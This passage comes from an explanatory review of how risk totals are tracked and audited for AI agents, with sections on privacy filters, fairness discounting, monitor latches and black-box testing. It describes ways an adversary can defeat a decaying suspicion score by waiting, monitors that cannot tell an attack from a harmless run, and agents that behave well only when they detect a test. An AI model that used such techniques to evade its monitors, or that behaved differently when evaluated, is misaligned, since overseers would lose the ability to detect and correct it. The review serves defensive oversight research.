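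*Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2023) then matched advanced composition, including its constants. Its filter keeps a running sum, S, of the squares of the ε values, including the next one, and stops the analyst before √(2 × ln(1/δ) × S) + S/2 exceeds the budget. With a budget of 5.76 and a δ of one in a million, it allows 100 answers at ε = 0.1 or 25 answers at ε = 0.2, because S is 1 in both cases. A plain sum would allow 57 of the smaller answers or 28 of the larger ones, so adding squares allows more answers only when there are many small ones.

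Whitehouse and colleagues also improved the odometer, but found that no odometer is tightest at every point. One that is tight early must be looser later, so a designer has to decide where precision matters most.

These successes depend on how the filter measures privacy loss. A single number such as ε leaves out detail about which losses are likely. A filter can instead track the full detail and stop when the combined result exceeds the budget, but *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) shows that this is safe only when the permitted queries satisfy two conditions: combining them always gives another permitted query, and any two can be ranked by how much they reveal. Otherwise, an analyst can follow the filter's rules and still exceed the budget, so the more precise method can be less safe than adding up single numbers.

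An auditor who recomputes an agent's risk total from a perfect trace can still make the same mistake by using a formula meant for a fixed plan.

Feldman and Zrnic also give each person in the database a separate privacy budget. If a study reports the average income in a neighbourhood, someone who earns close to the average barely affects the result and loses little privacy. Their filter drops each person from later analyses when that person's budget runs out, instead of assuming the worst-case loss for everyone. But each person's privacy loss depends on their data, so the tally of losses is sensitive too, and a hospital couldn't safely show it to every auditor.

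### The case for forgetting

None of these totals ever falls. In some other settings there are good reasons to let the past count for less, and the clearest come from research on fairness.

*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. In one, country A receives 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and country B receives the same in each of the last two. In the other, each country receives 10,000 doses every month. Both schedules give each country 40,000 doses in total, but the first leaves B without vaccine for two months. Whether the next shipment is fair depends on the earlier ones, and the verdict also depends on when someone checks.

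They proved that a finite memory can keep track of how well each party has done only if that measure takes finitely many values and a finite machine can recognise the histories that lead to each value. This is the same idea as the classes of histories in the last section. A count that can grow without limit doesn't meet this condition, although in practice most runs end before the memory is full.

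Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, argue that a total that keeps growing is a practical problem for agents that learn. If a person can receive up to 1 unit of benefit per step, their total can reach 10,000 after 10,000 steps. Kumar and Yeoh multiply the old total by a number γ, below 1, before adding each new benefit, so the total never exceeds 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the maximum is 10, and a past benefit loses half its weight in about 6.6 steps. With γ = 0.99, the maximum is 100, and halving takes about 69 steps.

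One test of this used a simulated allocator that gave out two items per step among ten recipients, two of whom always had high needs. Each version trained for a million steps. The version with a full record learned to allocate fairly when runs lasted up to 500 steps. In runs of 10,000 steps, it was no fairer than a version with no memory, but the versions with discounting still learned to allocate fairly.

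This is good evidence that unlimited totals can make learning harder, but weaker evidence that an agent has to forget. The allocator received the raw totals, which grew much larger in long runs, and large inputs alone can disrupt the training of a neural network. Alamdari and colleagues tried a memory that subtracts the smallest total from all the others, so that totals of 108, 108 and 110 become 0, 0 and 2. This keeps all the information needed for a rule that only concerns the gaps between people, and it might have kept Kumar and Yeoh's numbers small.

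Their other argument for discounting is about fairness. Suppose Alice is the only participant for ten steps and receives everything, and then Bob joins. An allocator with a complete record of past allocations would favour Bob until he caught up, even though nobody had treated him unfairly before he arrived. Discounting limits how long those ten steps count against Alice.

Privacy researchers have also studied fading. *Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration* (2024) analyses systems that publish running counts and protect each record less as it ages, so that the counts can be more accurate. The designer decides in advance how much protection an old record loses and can calculate the consequences. Refreshing the budget is riskier, because in the worst case it multiplies the privacy loss by the number of refreshes. If a hospital granted a new 10-point budget each year for five years,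 a patient whose record stayed in the database throughout could lose 50 points of privacy.

### Waiting for the score to fall

Discounting conveniently keeps the total bounded, but this can also make a limit meaningless. If the hospital reduced every group's total by a tenth each day, and one group asked for a 1-point answer daily, that group's total would approach 10 but never exceed it, so the agent would never refuse. After a year the group would have received 365 points' worth of disclosures.

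Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, similarly argue against forgetting past risk when agents perform successive tasks unsupervised. The usual safeguards for such agents start each task with a clean record, but the agent's memory and any progress an adversary has made carry over.

The first result concerns an adversary who spreads an attack over several tasks. Suppose everything the monitor sees over the whole run, including any memories the agent recalls, has the same probability distribution in an attack as in some kind of harmless run. The monitor must then raise an alarm equally often in both, however capable it is. If it catches 95% of these attacks, it also raises false alarms in 95% of those harmless runs. If other evidence always differs between the two, such as a record of who authorised a task, a monitor that checks it can detect every attack without false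 alarms.

The proof is short because the same calculation on identically distributed inputs gives identically distributed outputs. The result depends almost entirely on the premise that the two kinds of run look alike to the monitor, and Wu and colleagues are careful about it. Clearing the monitor's record between tasks doesn't make the runs look alike, and if they do look alike, storing what the monitor saw doesn't help. The result therefore supports giving monitors better evidence, but is little help in deciding whether they need a longer memory. In the hospital, two revealing counts requested in separate sessions would not meet the premise, because a monitor that kept both could notice the pattern. The result also covers only detection, and an alarm may come after the damage is done.

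Their second result is directly about fading. They consider a risk score that a monitor updates after each task:

new score = the larger of (evidence from this task) and (γ × old score)

A gate blocks certain actions while the score is at or above a threshold. Suppose strong evidence sets the score to 1.0, the threshold is 0.5, and the score shrinks by a tenth each step. Without new evidence, the score goes to 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.53 and then 0.48, so the gate opens after 7 steps. The general formula, which rounds the fraction down to a whole number, is:

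waiting time = ⌊ln(starting score / threshold) / ln(1/γ)⌋ + 1

The formula doesn't include the length of the run, so an adversary has to wait 7 steps whether the agent runs for 20 steps or 20,000. Slower decay lengthens the wait, to 69 steps with γ = 0.99, but the wait is still fixed. If the starting score is only slightly above the threshold, decay is no better than a full reset, because a score of 0.55 falls below the threshold, to 0.495, after one step.

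This score measures how suspicious the worst recent event was. It isn't a risk total in the sense used so far, because the formula takes the larger of two numbers instead of adding them. Many small events can therefore occur without raising it. For example, ten tasks that each produce evidence of 0.4 leave the score at 0.4.

### A latch instead of decay

Wu and colleagues' remedy is part of LoopHarness, a system that runs outside the agent's ordinary safeguards. The score decays normally until a fixed rule detects a violation, such as resubmitting work that the system had already rejected, or raising a memory entry's trust level without a signed authorisation. From then on γ is 1 and the score can't fall, which they call a latch. A high score alone doesn't trigger the latch, and neither does a reviewer's uncertainty or an authorised action with serious consequences. If they did, ordinary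 but important work could restrict the agent permanently.

The experiment compared the latch to decay and to a full reset, with 200 attack runs per setting. Evidence set the risk score to 0.8, the threshold was 0.5, and the decaying score lost 30% per step. The table shows how often the attack succeeded after different numbers of quiet steps.

| Rule for the score | 1 quiet step | 2 quiet steps | 4 quiet steps |
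|---|---|---|---|
| Reset after each task | 97.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| Decay | 0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Latch | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The decaying score fell from 0.56 after one quiet step to 0.39 after two, so the gate opened at the step calculated from the formula. The latch also depends on enforcement, since 97% of these attacks succeeded again when Wu and colleagues removed the component that acts on the score.

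Across five kinds of attack and 1,000 runs, attacks succeeded in 0.1% of runs with the full system and in 88.4% to 97.6% with the simpler defences. The full system completed 96.9% of the target tasks in matching runs without an attack. These results show that the components work as designed, but they are much weaker evidence of how the system would perform against an unfamiliar adversary, because Wu and colleagues aimed each kind of attack at one component, and most of the simpler defences lacked the evidence to recognise it. They present the test as a check of the system's rules, not as an estimate of how well the system generalises. They also used only one random seed and one assignment of models to roles.

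In a separate test on held-back tasks, where the attacks left evidence within a single task, the ordinary safeguards alone did much better. Attacks succeeded in 6.2% of runs, whether the runs had 10 steps or 20. This corrects a calculation in the paper's introduction, in which a defence that stops 95% of attacks per task has a more than even chance of failing at least once in 14 tasks. The calculation assumes that every task gives the adversary a fresh chance, but as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, a safeguard that follows fixed rules will block the same attempt every time.

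LoopHarness also keeps a true count, which never decays. It counts irreversible actions that break the authorisation rules or are linked to evidence of an attack, and stops the agent when the count reaches a budget B. If up to m such actions can happen between checks, the count can't exceed B + m − 1. With a budget of 3 and at most 2 actions between checks, the maximum is 4. This limit holds without the latch or any language model's judgement, but only if every irreversible action passes through the counter. It doesn't cover harmful actions that satisfy the written rules. For those, the system relies on a checking model having some minimum chance of noticing each one, and the experiments don't establish what that chance is.

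The latch has a serious drawback, because the tested version has no way to release it. In runs where the adversary's only aim was to trigger the latch, the agent never completed all of its tasks, whereas with the ordinary safeguards alone it completed them every time. None of these runs recorded a forced halt, the event that alerts the operator. Anyone who can cause one violation can therefore disable part of the agent's work, possibly unnoticed. Wu and colleagues suggest adding an authenticated way to clear specific restrictions.

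The latch also depends on an action breaking a listed rule. An adversary who acts suspiciously without breaking one faces only the decaying score, and can still wait for it to fall.

### Which risks may fade?

One way to decide whether the total may fade is to ask whether waiting reduces the risk. A robot's motor heats up during use and cools when it rests, so a total that falls at the rate of cooling matches the real danger, and the motor is safe to use again once it has cooled. Waiting doesn't reduce the risk from a disclosure, because the researchers still have the answers. If the hospital's total fades anyway, the next disclosure will look safer than it is.

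By this test, the query lockout in the first section, which counts repeats over 30 days, is a weak defence against averaging. If the software adds fresh noise each time and the records don't change, a user who stays within seven repeats every 30 days can collect about 85 noisy copies of the same count in a year and average them to reduce the noise by a factor of about nine. A 30-day limit suits a harm that wears off in 30 days, such as a temporary load on a server.

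With fairness, past differences may fade from the total in some cases but not in others. It can be reasonable to forget the ten steps before Bob arrived, but people who fell ill in country B while it waited for vaccine don't recover when the totals become equal. Discounting treats both gaps the same way, so someone has to decide which past differences still matter.

A suspicion score is evidence about a risk, so whether it should fade depends on what causes the alarms. If most come from random faults, a long quiet period is a good reason to lower the score. If an adversary can choose when to act, it may be waiting, so a quiet period alone shouldn't clear the agent. If a person investigates the alarm and finds a harmless cause, that is a much better reason to reset the score.

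Limited storage is rarely a good reason to let a safety total fade, since a counter that goes up to 10,000 needs only 14 bits. Kumar and Yeoh had difficulty training an agent on large numbers, not storing them. An organisation can give the agent a discounted or rescaled number to learn from, while the harness keeps the full total and uses it to decide what the agent may do.

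## Can testing from outside reveal what an agent is tracking?

A risk total kept in the harness helps an auditor only if the auditor can read it. Outside auditors often see only the requests an agent receives and the replies it gives. They may want to use these to work out the true total, or to find out whether the agent is keeping count. Engineers have studied both problems for decades, mostly for machines much simpler than language models.

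### Keeping a list of possible totals

Suppose the hospital's data-protection office can see when the agent answers or refuses a research group, but not how many points each answer counted for. The four sizes of answer then look identical to it. *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (Zhao, Yin and Li, 2022) calls this kind of filter an observation mask.

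The office can't calculate the total, but it can keep a list of the totals that are still possible. After each visible event, it replaces each total on the list with all the totals that event could have led to from there. A machine that does this is called an observer, and *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (Yin, 2019) describes how to build one. The table shows the office's list for one sequence of events, with and without the assumption that the agent follows the 10-point rule.

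| Visible event | Possible totals if the agent may break the rule | Possible totals if the agent follows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Answer | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| Answer | 2 to 8 | 2 to 8 |
| Answer | 3 to 10, or over the limit | 3 to 10 |
| Refusal | 3 to 10, or over the limit | 7 to 10 |
| Answer | 4 to 10, or over the limit | 8 to 10 |
| Answer | 5 to 10, or over the limit | 9 or 10 |
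| Answer | 6 to 10, or over the limit | 10 |

In the right-hand column, the refusal is very informative, because an agent that follows the rule refuses only at totals of 7 or more. After three more answers, the office knows the total exactly. But the office is inferring the total from the agent's refusals, so it can't use this reasoning to check whether the agent counts correctly. To check that, it needs the middle column, where the refusal reveals nothing.

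The office can also work out an earlier total from later events. If an agent that follows the rule gives ten answers, each must have added 1 point, so the total after the first answer was 1.

An observer can be very large, because in the worst case the number of lists grows exponentially with the number of hidden states. The hospital example has 12 hidden states (totals of 0 to 10, and "over the limit"), which could form 4,095 different lists, although only 12 of them can occur. Yin points out that an overseer following a live system doesn't have to build all the lists in advance, because updating the current one takes little computation.

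### Hidden events that always show, and ones that never do

A system is diagnosable if the observer always recognises a hidden event within a bounded delay. Suppose the hidden event is the agent exceeding the 10-point limit, and the group keeps receiving answers. The agent can exceed the limit with the third answer at the earliest, for example if the answers add 4, 4 and 3 points. Each answer adds at least 1 point, so by the eleventh the office can be certain that the agent has exceeded the limit. The delay is therefore never more than eight answers. The definition assumes that the system keeps running, so if the group stops asking after its third answer, the office may never find out about a violation.

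Now suppose some answers, such as the number of beds on a ward, add nothing to the total. However many answers the office sees, all of them may be of this kind, so it can never be certain that the agent exceeded the limit. The violation is then opaque. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, notes that an observer can still sometimes know that an opaque event has not happened. After two answers, for instance, the total is at most 8, so the office knows that the agent has not exceeded the limit.

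Some systems are neither diagnosable nor opaque. If the office could recognise only 4-point answers, three of them would prove a violation. Four 3-point answers would also exceed the limit, but the office could not distinguish them from four 0-point answers.

Bollig also gives an example of a system that shows one signal until some time after a hidden error, then switches permanently to another. The observer eventually recognises every error, but the delay before the switch has no limit, so the system isn't diagnosable in the bounded sense. A safety office that has to act by a deadline can't rely on this kind of eventual recognition.

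Diagnosability is easier to check than opacity. A system isn't diagnosable if two endless runs look the same but only one contains the hidden event. A computer can search for such runs by tracking pairs of hidden states, and 12 states give only 144 pairs. Opacity requires a possible innocent explanation for every visible sequence, and checking this can mean tracking whole lists of hidden states. Yin reports that checking opacity is PSPACE-complete, so there is probably no fast general method.

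A system may need to be diagnosable to one observer and opaque to another. For example, a hospital might want its own office to recognise every violation without letting outsiders learn anything about particular patients from the agent's refusals.

All these calculations need a correct model of the system. The office has to know which answers are possible and what they can cost. Even an auditor with a full record of the costs would have to add them up correctly. To find out how an unfamiliar agent behaves, the auditor has to test it.

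### Tests that reach the limit

Suppose an auditor can send the agent questions worth 1, 2, 3 or 4 points, and also neutral messages that ask for no patient data. The table shows how four agents would do on four tests. An agent passes a test if it gives every answer the rule permits and withholds every answer the rule forbids.

| Agent | Two 4-point questions | Three 4-point questions | Eleven 1-point questions | Two 4-point questions, 50 neutral messages, another 4-point question |
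|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts correctly | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Never counts | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Gives two answers, then refuses | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Resets its count after 50 neutral messages | pass | pass | pass | fail |

The agent that never counts passes only the test that stays within 10 points. The agent that gives two answers and then refuses is counting answers instead of points, and it fails only when it refuses answers that the rule permits.

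The agent that resets passes every test with fewer than 50 neutral messages in a row. An auditor who suspects a reset can find it with one long test, but another agent might reset after 500 messages. In *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, Vaandrager and Melse (2024) argue more generally that any finite set of tests has a longest test, and a system can behave correctly for that many inputs and differently afterwards. Therefore, no finite set of tests can prove that an agent follows the rule unless the auditor assumes something about the agent.

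Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020), in *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*, proved that if a tester assumes nothing about a system, even infinitely many tests can't verify that it obeys a prohibition, such as a ban on answers that take the total above 10. One forbidden answer proves that the system violates the ban. But if the system may behave differently when the same test is repeated, all the good behaviour an auditor has seen could also have come from a system capable of anything, including forbidden answers.

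Obligations work the other way round. A single answer proves that the agent can answer, but a refusal doesn't prove that it can't, because it might answer next time. If the auditor knows that the agent always responds, and responds the same way to the same inputs, one refusal refutes the obligation. Testers often make this assumption without stating it, and testing alone can't justify it.

Language models often choose their words partly at random, so an agent may break the rule in only some runs of the same test. If it does so once in every 1,000 runs, an auditor who repeats the test 100 times will miss the fault about 90% of the time.

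### What a bound on the agent's states buys

Testing can prove much more if the auditor knows the maximum number of internal states the agent can have. Xie and Dang explain in *Model-checking Driven Black-box Testing Algorithms for Systems with Unspecified Components* that a tester who also knows the possible inputs and can reliably reset the system can recover an equivalent version of its internal structure. They assume the system is deterministic.

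"Equivalent" here means that the recovered machine responds to every sequence of inputs as the real one does. Testing would recover the same machine from an agent that stores the points used, one that stores the points left, and one that stores neither and adds up the whole conversation each time. Testing can therefore reveal which differences between histories affect the agent's behaviour, but not how the agent represents them. If an agent keeps a correct tally but ignores it, testing won't reveal the tally.

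The reset also has to erase everything. If the agent keeps a memory file between conversations, earlier tests can affect later ones even if each test starts a new conversation.

The main difficulty is the number of tests required. An agent with more than the 11 states it needs for counting could use the extra ones as a combination lock, behaving correctly until it receives one particular sequence of inputs. This example goes back to the computer scientist Edward Moore in the 1950s. With five kinds of input, there are 5^10, or about 9.8 million, possible ten-step combinations, and each further step multiplies that number by five. Test suites guaranteed to find every fault therefore grow exponentially with the number of extra states they allow for.

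Vaandrager and Melse argue that a small bound is rarely realistic, because each yes-or-no variable added to a program can double its number of states. One such variable could take the hospital agent from 11 states to 22, and 5^11 is already about 49 million. A language model's behaviour can depend on any part of a long context, so no useful bound of this kind is available.

They instead assume that every state of the system is within a few steps of a situation the tester already knows how to reach. They prove that two established methods for choosing tests, called Wp and HSI, find every fault under this assumption too. In the hospital example, a suite that allows for two extra states was previously known to cover agents with up to 13 states. They show that it also covers agents with more than 200 states, provided that each state is at most two inputs away from one of the 11 known situations.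 It still doesn't cover the agent that resets after 50 neutral messages, because some of that agent's states are 49 steps away.

Without any bound, an auditor can still search in a way that eventually succeeds. *Black-Box Testing Liveness Properties of Partially Observable Stochastic Systems* (Esparza and Grande, 2023) studies systems with finitely many states that run partly at random, where the tester can only watch and restart. For a rule whose violations show up in a finite run, the tester can run the system for one step, restart, run it for two steps, and so on. If violations have any probability above zero, this finds one with probability 1, but it may take extremely long. For example, if each test input were chosen at random from the five kinds, the chance that 50 given inputs would all be neutral would be about 1 in 10^35. The strategy also provides no point at which the auditor can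 stop and declare the agent safe.

### Letting the rule choose the tests

Black box checking uses the rule itself to decide what to test. Doron Peled, Moshe Vardi and Mihalis Yannakakis proposed it in 1999. It repeats these steps:

1. A learning program sends inputs to the system and builds a simple model of how it seems to work.
2. A model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a model, looks for a run that breaks the rule.
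3. If it finds one, the tester tries that run on the real system. Either the system breaks the rule too, or it behaves differently from the model, and the learning program corrects the model.
4. If the model never breaks the rule, the tester looks for inputs on which the system and the model differ. Any difference leads to a better model. If the tester finds none, the process ends.

Suppose the learning program has asked the hospital agent a few small questions and the agent has answered them all, so the program's first model is an agent that always answers. The model checker finds that this model would break the rule by answering three 4-point questions, so the tester asks the real agent three 4-point questions. If the agent answers them all, the tester has found a violation. If it refuses the third, the model is wrong, and the learning program adds a state to it. Either way, the method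 tests the limit directly, which an auditor asking typical questions might never reach.

The original method needs an upper bound on the number of states in the system. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) sets out the full procedure. The tester first compares the system with the model on the assumption that the system has no more states than the model, then allows for one more state at a time until reaching the bound. The tests that take the least work come first, and the work becomes exponential only when the tester has to allow for states that the model lacks.

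In *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) tested black box checking on 77 models of real software, including Bluetooth devices, programs for secure network connections and industrial controllers. When the complete model could be learned, black box checking found violations with an average of 3.4% of the queries needed to learn that model first and then check it. In a set of 30 industrial controllers from a 2019 competition, it found 94% of the safety rule violations, even though learning the complete model was often impractical. One of these controllers had 3,966 states, but models with an average of 29 states were enough to show that it broke 5 of its 17 rules.

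They also compared the method with a tester that chose its inputs at random from those it hadn't yet tried. On the simpler systems, black box checking found every known violation in every repetition. The random tester found about 70% of them at least once, and only about a quarter of those in every repetition, although it was allowed ten times as many tests.

This is good evidence that a small, partly wrong model can direct an auditor to real violations. It is weaker evidence about language-model agents, because the experiments used simulations of deterministic systems, built from models that earlier researchers had already managed to learn. The method also needs an adapter to turn an abstract input such as "3-point question" into an actual message. If an agent's behaviour depends on wording that the adapter never varies, the learned model will miss that dependence. The method missed 6% of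 the violations among the industrial controllers, so finding no violations doesn't prove an agent safe.

### Agents that react to signs of a test

An agent might count correctly only when something suggests it is being tested, such as invented patient names or a research group called "Audit". Longer tests won't reveal this if they all contain the same cue.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, studies this problem for alignment, meaning whether a system follows its intended goals and rules in every situation. He calls two accounts of a system normatively indistinguishable if they differ in the goals or rules they attribute to it but predict exactly the same test results, with the same probabilities. His theorem has three assumptions:

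- The evaluator sees only a finite set of interactions.
- The system may respond to information that is correlated with being in an evaluation.
- At least two of the possible accounts agree on everything in the evaluation and differ elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no test of behaviour within that evaluation can determine which account is true. The proof works like that of Wu and colleagues for attacks that look identical to harmless runs, and here too the premises assume much of the conclusion, since the third states that the evaluation misses a difference. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that repeating the same kind of test doesn't help. The agent need not be deceptive, since it may have learned to rely on a feature that happens to be common in tests.

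In a simulation, Santos-Grueiro compared two agents that had to cross a grid containing lava. One always avoided the lava, and the other took a risky shortcut when it saw few guardrails. Guardrails were always present in the evaluation, and both agents failed in about 0.01% of 100,000 runs. When guardrails were present only half the time, the careful agent failed in 0.02% of runs and the other in 48%.

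He also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output "refuse" when its instructions told it that it was being evaluated and "comply" when they told it that it was deployed. It chose correctly for every new prompt when the instructions were worded exactly as in training, but in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases when they were reworded. In those cases it usually produced neither label, and 959 of the 960 labels it did produce were "refuse". The experiment proves that such a model can exist, but he built this one to behave this way, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one. The results also suggest that an auditor could have exposed this model by rewording the instructions.

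Making tests look more like normal use limits how differently an agent can behave. Santos-Grueiro gives a bound:

largest difference in behaviour ≤ √(2 × information about the setting)

The left side is the largest difference between tests and normal use in the probability of any set of actions. The right side depends on how much information, in nats, the agent's full set of observations provides about which setting it is in. If this is 0.005 nats, the probability of breaking the rule can differ by at most 10 percentage points. If it is zero, the agent must behave the same way in both settings. When the two settings are equally likely, an obvious cue provides up to about 0.69 nats, which raises the bound above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. An auditor would also find it hard to measure how much information an agent can extract from a long conversation.

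Santos-Grueiro doesn't conclude that behavioural tests are useless. They can still find violations and show how the agent behaves in the conditions they cover.

### What changes with access to the inside

An overseer who can inspect the agent's code can sometimes prove that a behaviour is impossible, which testing alone can't do. Suppose the hospital's total is a counter in the harness, and the code shows that the harness decides whether to release the next answer using only this counter and the amount that answer would add to it. The overseer can set the counter to each of its 11 values and try each of the four question sizes. These 44 checks cover every case for that decision. The code also shows whether anything can reset the counter, so the overseer needn't test ever longer quiet periods. The proof depends on using the code to rule behaviours out. As Torabi Dashti and Basin point out,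 using it only to choose better inputs isn't enough.

A tally inside a neural network is much harder to check, because the overseer can't read off what each number means or how many distinct states matter. Methods for extracting a small automaton from a trained network try to recover this information. Santos-Grueiro suggests that internal evidence could distinguish systems that behave alike in tests, but considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects reliable alignment and not just a response to cues in the test.

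Saving and restoring the agent's state helps even when the overseer can't interpret that state. The overseer can bring the agent to a total of 8, save its state, and ask a 1-point, a 2-point and a 3-point question, restoring the saved state before each one. Without a saved copy, the overseer has to repeat the whole history for each question, and an agent that behaves partly at random may reach a different state each time. The overseer can also repeat one question from the saved state to see how often the agent would break the rule.

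Saved states from normal use are especially valuable because they contain a real history that an auditor would find hard to imitate. The wording of the new question still matters, because it can reveal the test. The copy must also contain everything that affects the agent's next action, including its context, its memory file, the harness's counters and any outside database it consults. If the copy omits the database holding the running total, the restored agent may answer a question that the original would have refused.

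## How well do auditors reconstruct the risk total from a full record of actions?

An auditor with a complete and accurate trace can calculate the risk total instead of guessing it from the agent's refusals. The trace usually doesn't contain the total itself. In the hospital example, it might show that a research group asked how many patients over 60 had a certain operation, and that the agent replied "212". To calculate the group's total, the auditor has to assign the right number of points to each answer and then update the total correctly. A mistake in either step makes the total wrong, even if every entry in the trace is right.

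### Runs that end in the same action

Cong and colleagues built their 100 pairs of office workflows to test whether an auditor can work out the relevant facts from a run. For each pair, they wrote a workflow that complied with company policy, then edited the earlier steps so that the same final action would break it. They kept a pair only if neither the final action nor any single earlier step revealed the violation. The verdict also had to stay the same when they reworded or reordered the steps without changing the facts the policy depends on.

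The pairs cover four mechanisms, with 25 pairs for each:

- **Accumulation:** An agent submits a form to a marketing partner. This breaks the policy if the form combines customers' identities with their purchase histories, but not if it contains only group statistics.
- **Destination:** An agent sends an order notification. The recipient may or may not be the verified customer for that order.
- **Authorisation:** An agent publishes a promotional update, which is a violation if nobody has given the required approval.
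- **Change of goal:** A user asks for new banner text on a website, and the agent saves the settings. In the forbidden version, it has changed a different setting.

| Mechanism | Violations caught from the final action alone | Violations caught with earlier steps and surrounding records |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | 2 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Destination | 3 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Authorisation | 1 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
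| Change of goal | 3 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

With the fuller evidence, the model also approved 94% of the permitted versions. Four other models caught between 88% and 97% of the violations. Of these, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the most but also wrongly flagged 18% of the permitted versions.

Accumulation here means that ordinary facts become sensitive when combined, as the hospital's counts of 41 and 42 do, not that points add up over a long run.

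### Reading the whole trace and missing the violation

Cong and colleagues also tested several guardrails, which are filters that can block an agent's actions. The table shows how many violations that depend on earlier steps each guardrail let through.

| Guardrail | Violations let through |
|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 100% |
| Fixed rules applied to single steps | 100% |
| Fixed rules applied to the whole trace | 92% |
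| Language model judging the current action | 67% |
| GuardAgent, which uses a language model to reason about the run | 39% |

The guardrail that applied fixed rules to the whole trace let through almost everything, even though it had all the earlier steps. Cong and colleagues attribute this to the guardrail never building a record of the facts that the policy depends on. For example, a fixed rule can detect that an agent opened a pricing file and later sent an email, but this doesn't establish whether the email contains any prices.

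The comparison doesn't isolate that explanation, however, because the auditor that caught 96% was a language model and also received surrounding records such as approvals and sensitivity labels. Cong and colleagues report that a reader with the full trace but no such record of facts also fell short, but they give no figure.

In a more helpful check against human judgement, two people labelled 148 cases without knowing the intended answers. For cases that depend on earlier steps, their instructions included the user's request, the steps, the final action and the policies, but not the surrounding records. The model still found 92% of the violations the people identified and agreed with them on 92% of the permitted cases. This suggests the trace alone is often enough for a reader who works out the right facts from it.

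The benchmark can't show how common these violations are in practice. Cong and colleagues wrote the cases so that the final action would look harmless, so the 9% is largely a result of the design. The guardrail scores also rely on the model auditor's verdicts, so anything the auditor tends to miss affects those scores too.

### Four weeks at an online retailer

Cong and colleagues then audited a retailer's marketing agent over four weeks. The agent completed 92% of its tasks, and 8% of risky workflows ended in a violation. The violation rate was 61% when the auditor judged the agent's proposed final actions against everything that had happened before. The two rates can differ because a draft email may contain restricted information before anyone sends it.

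Each flagged action was replayed in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do no harm, and checked against fixed rules to confirm that it broke the policy. But the replay started from the facts the auditor had reconstructed. If the auditor wrongly concluded that a draft contained internal prices, the replay would have confirmed the error.

Under the paper's definitions, the 61% is a share of risky workflows, not of all the agent's work, and the paper doesn't give the number of workflows. The audit took place offline, so it didn't test whether blocking these actions would have prevented harm. It cost about 0.3 cents and took about half a second per action.

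### Rewriting the rule after every step

An auditor can also divide the work, with a language model labelling each step and ordinary code updating the state. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, tested this approach with rules written in linear temporal logic. This is a formal language for statements about sequences of events, with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". (The same three researchers worked on the vaccine example in the discussion of fairness.)

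Their method, TRAC, replaces the rule after each step with whatever the rest of the run still has to satisfy. One rule in their experiments allows an agent to load package 1 into a truck at most once:

| What happens | What the rest of the run must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Start | Load package 1 at most once |
| The agent drives to the depot | Load package 1 at most once |
| The agent loads package 1 | Never load package 1 |
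| The agent unloads package 1 | Never load package 1 |
| The agent loads package 1 again | Nothing can satisfy the rule, so this is a violation |

The rewritten rule serves the same purpose as the overseer's tally, because histories that produce the same rewritten rule are equivalent. An auditor can also use it to see which step changed the rule and what the agent must still do or avoid. The hospital's 10-point limit could also be written in this language, but the formula would be long, and a counter would be much simpler.

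Alamdari and colleagues proved that if the labels are always correct, every violation that TRAC reports is real. TRAC can miss violations of some unusual formulas because the rewriting doesn't fully simplify them.

TRAC was tested on runs from three simulated settings, in which language-model agents delivered packages, cooked meals and took scientific measurements. The agents knew the rules but sometimes broke them, and each auditor had to find every violation. TRAC with a language model as labeller did best in all three settings. Even with small models as labellers, it did better than the largest models judging the runs on their own.

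In one version of the test, the judging models also received a correct list of the relevant facts at every step. This didn't reliably improve their scores, so they had trouble applying the rules across many steps, not just recognising what had happened.

The scoring favours TRAC, however, because the "correct" answers came from TRAC itself, running on perfect labels. Any mistake in translating a rule into logic would therefore have gone unnoticed. This version of TRAC also restarts a rule after each violation. If an agent loaded the same package three times, a monitor that restarted after the second loading could treat the third as the first. A judge correctly reporting both extra loadings would then lose marks. Restarting would be worse for a risk budget, because a research group's total would return to zero once it exceeded its 10 points.

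The accuracy of the total also depends heavily on the labels. The labelling models were 98% to 99% accurate in the science setting, but only 77% to 79% accurate in the delivery setting. If a labeller assigns the right number of points to 98% of answers and its errors are independent, it has only about a 36% chance of labelling 50 answers all correctly. Some errors may cancel out, but the code that adds the points can't detect the ones that don't.

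### How distance and complexity affect a judge

Alamdari and colleagues also tested language models on artificial traces with trivial labelling. Each step described a random combination of animal, shape, colour and number, such as a red oval next to a deer. The model had to decide whether one event occurred and another followed later.

With a simple rule, smaller models began to fail when about 10 steps separated the events, and their accuracy fell almost to chance as the distance grew towards 1,000 steps. The strongest models handled this rule well, but they declined in the same way with a more complex rule that 16 different sequences of events could satisfy. Adding rules, or details at each step, also made the models less accurate.

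The models in these experiments had no tools and date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models probably do better. A model that can write and run code could also avoid much of the problem by writing a program to track the rule, dividing the work as TRAC does.

### Predicting a violation before it happens

An overseer who knows the current state may also want to estimate how likely a violation is in the next few steps. One way is to use a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one.

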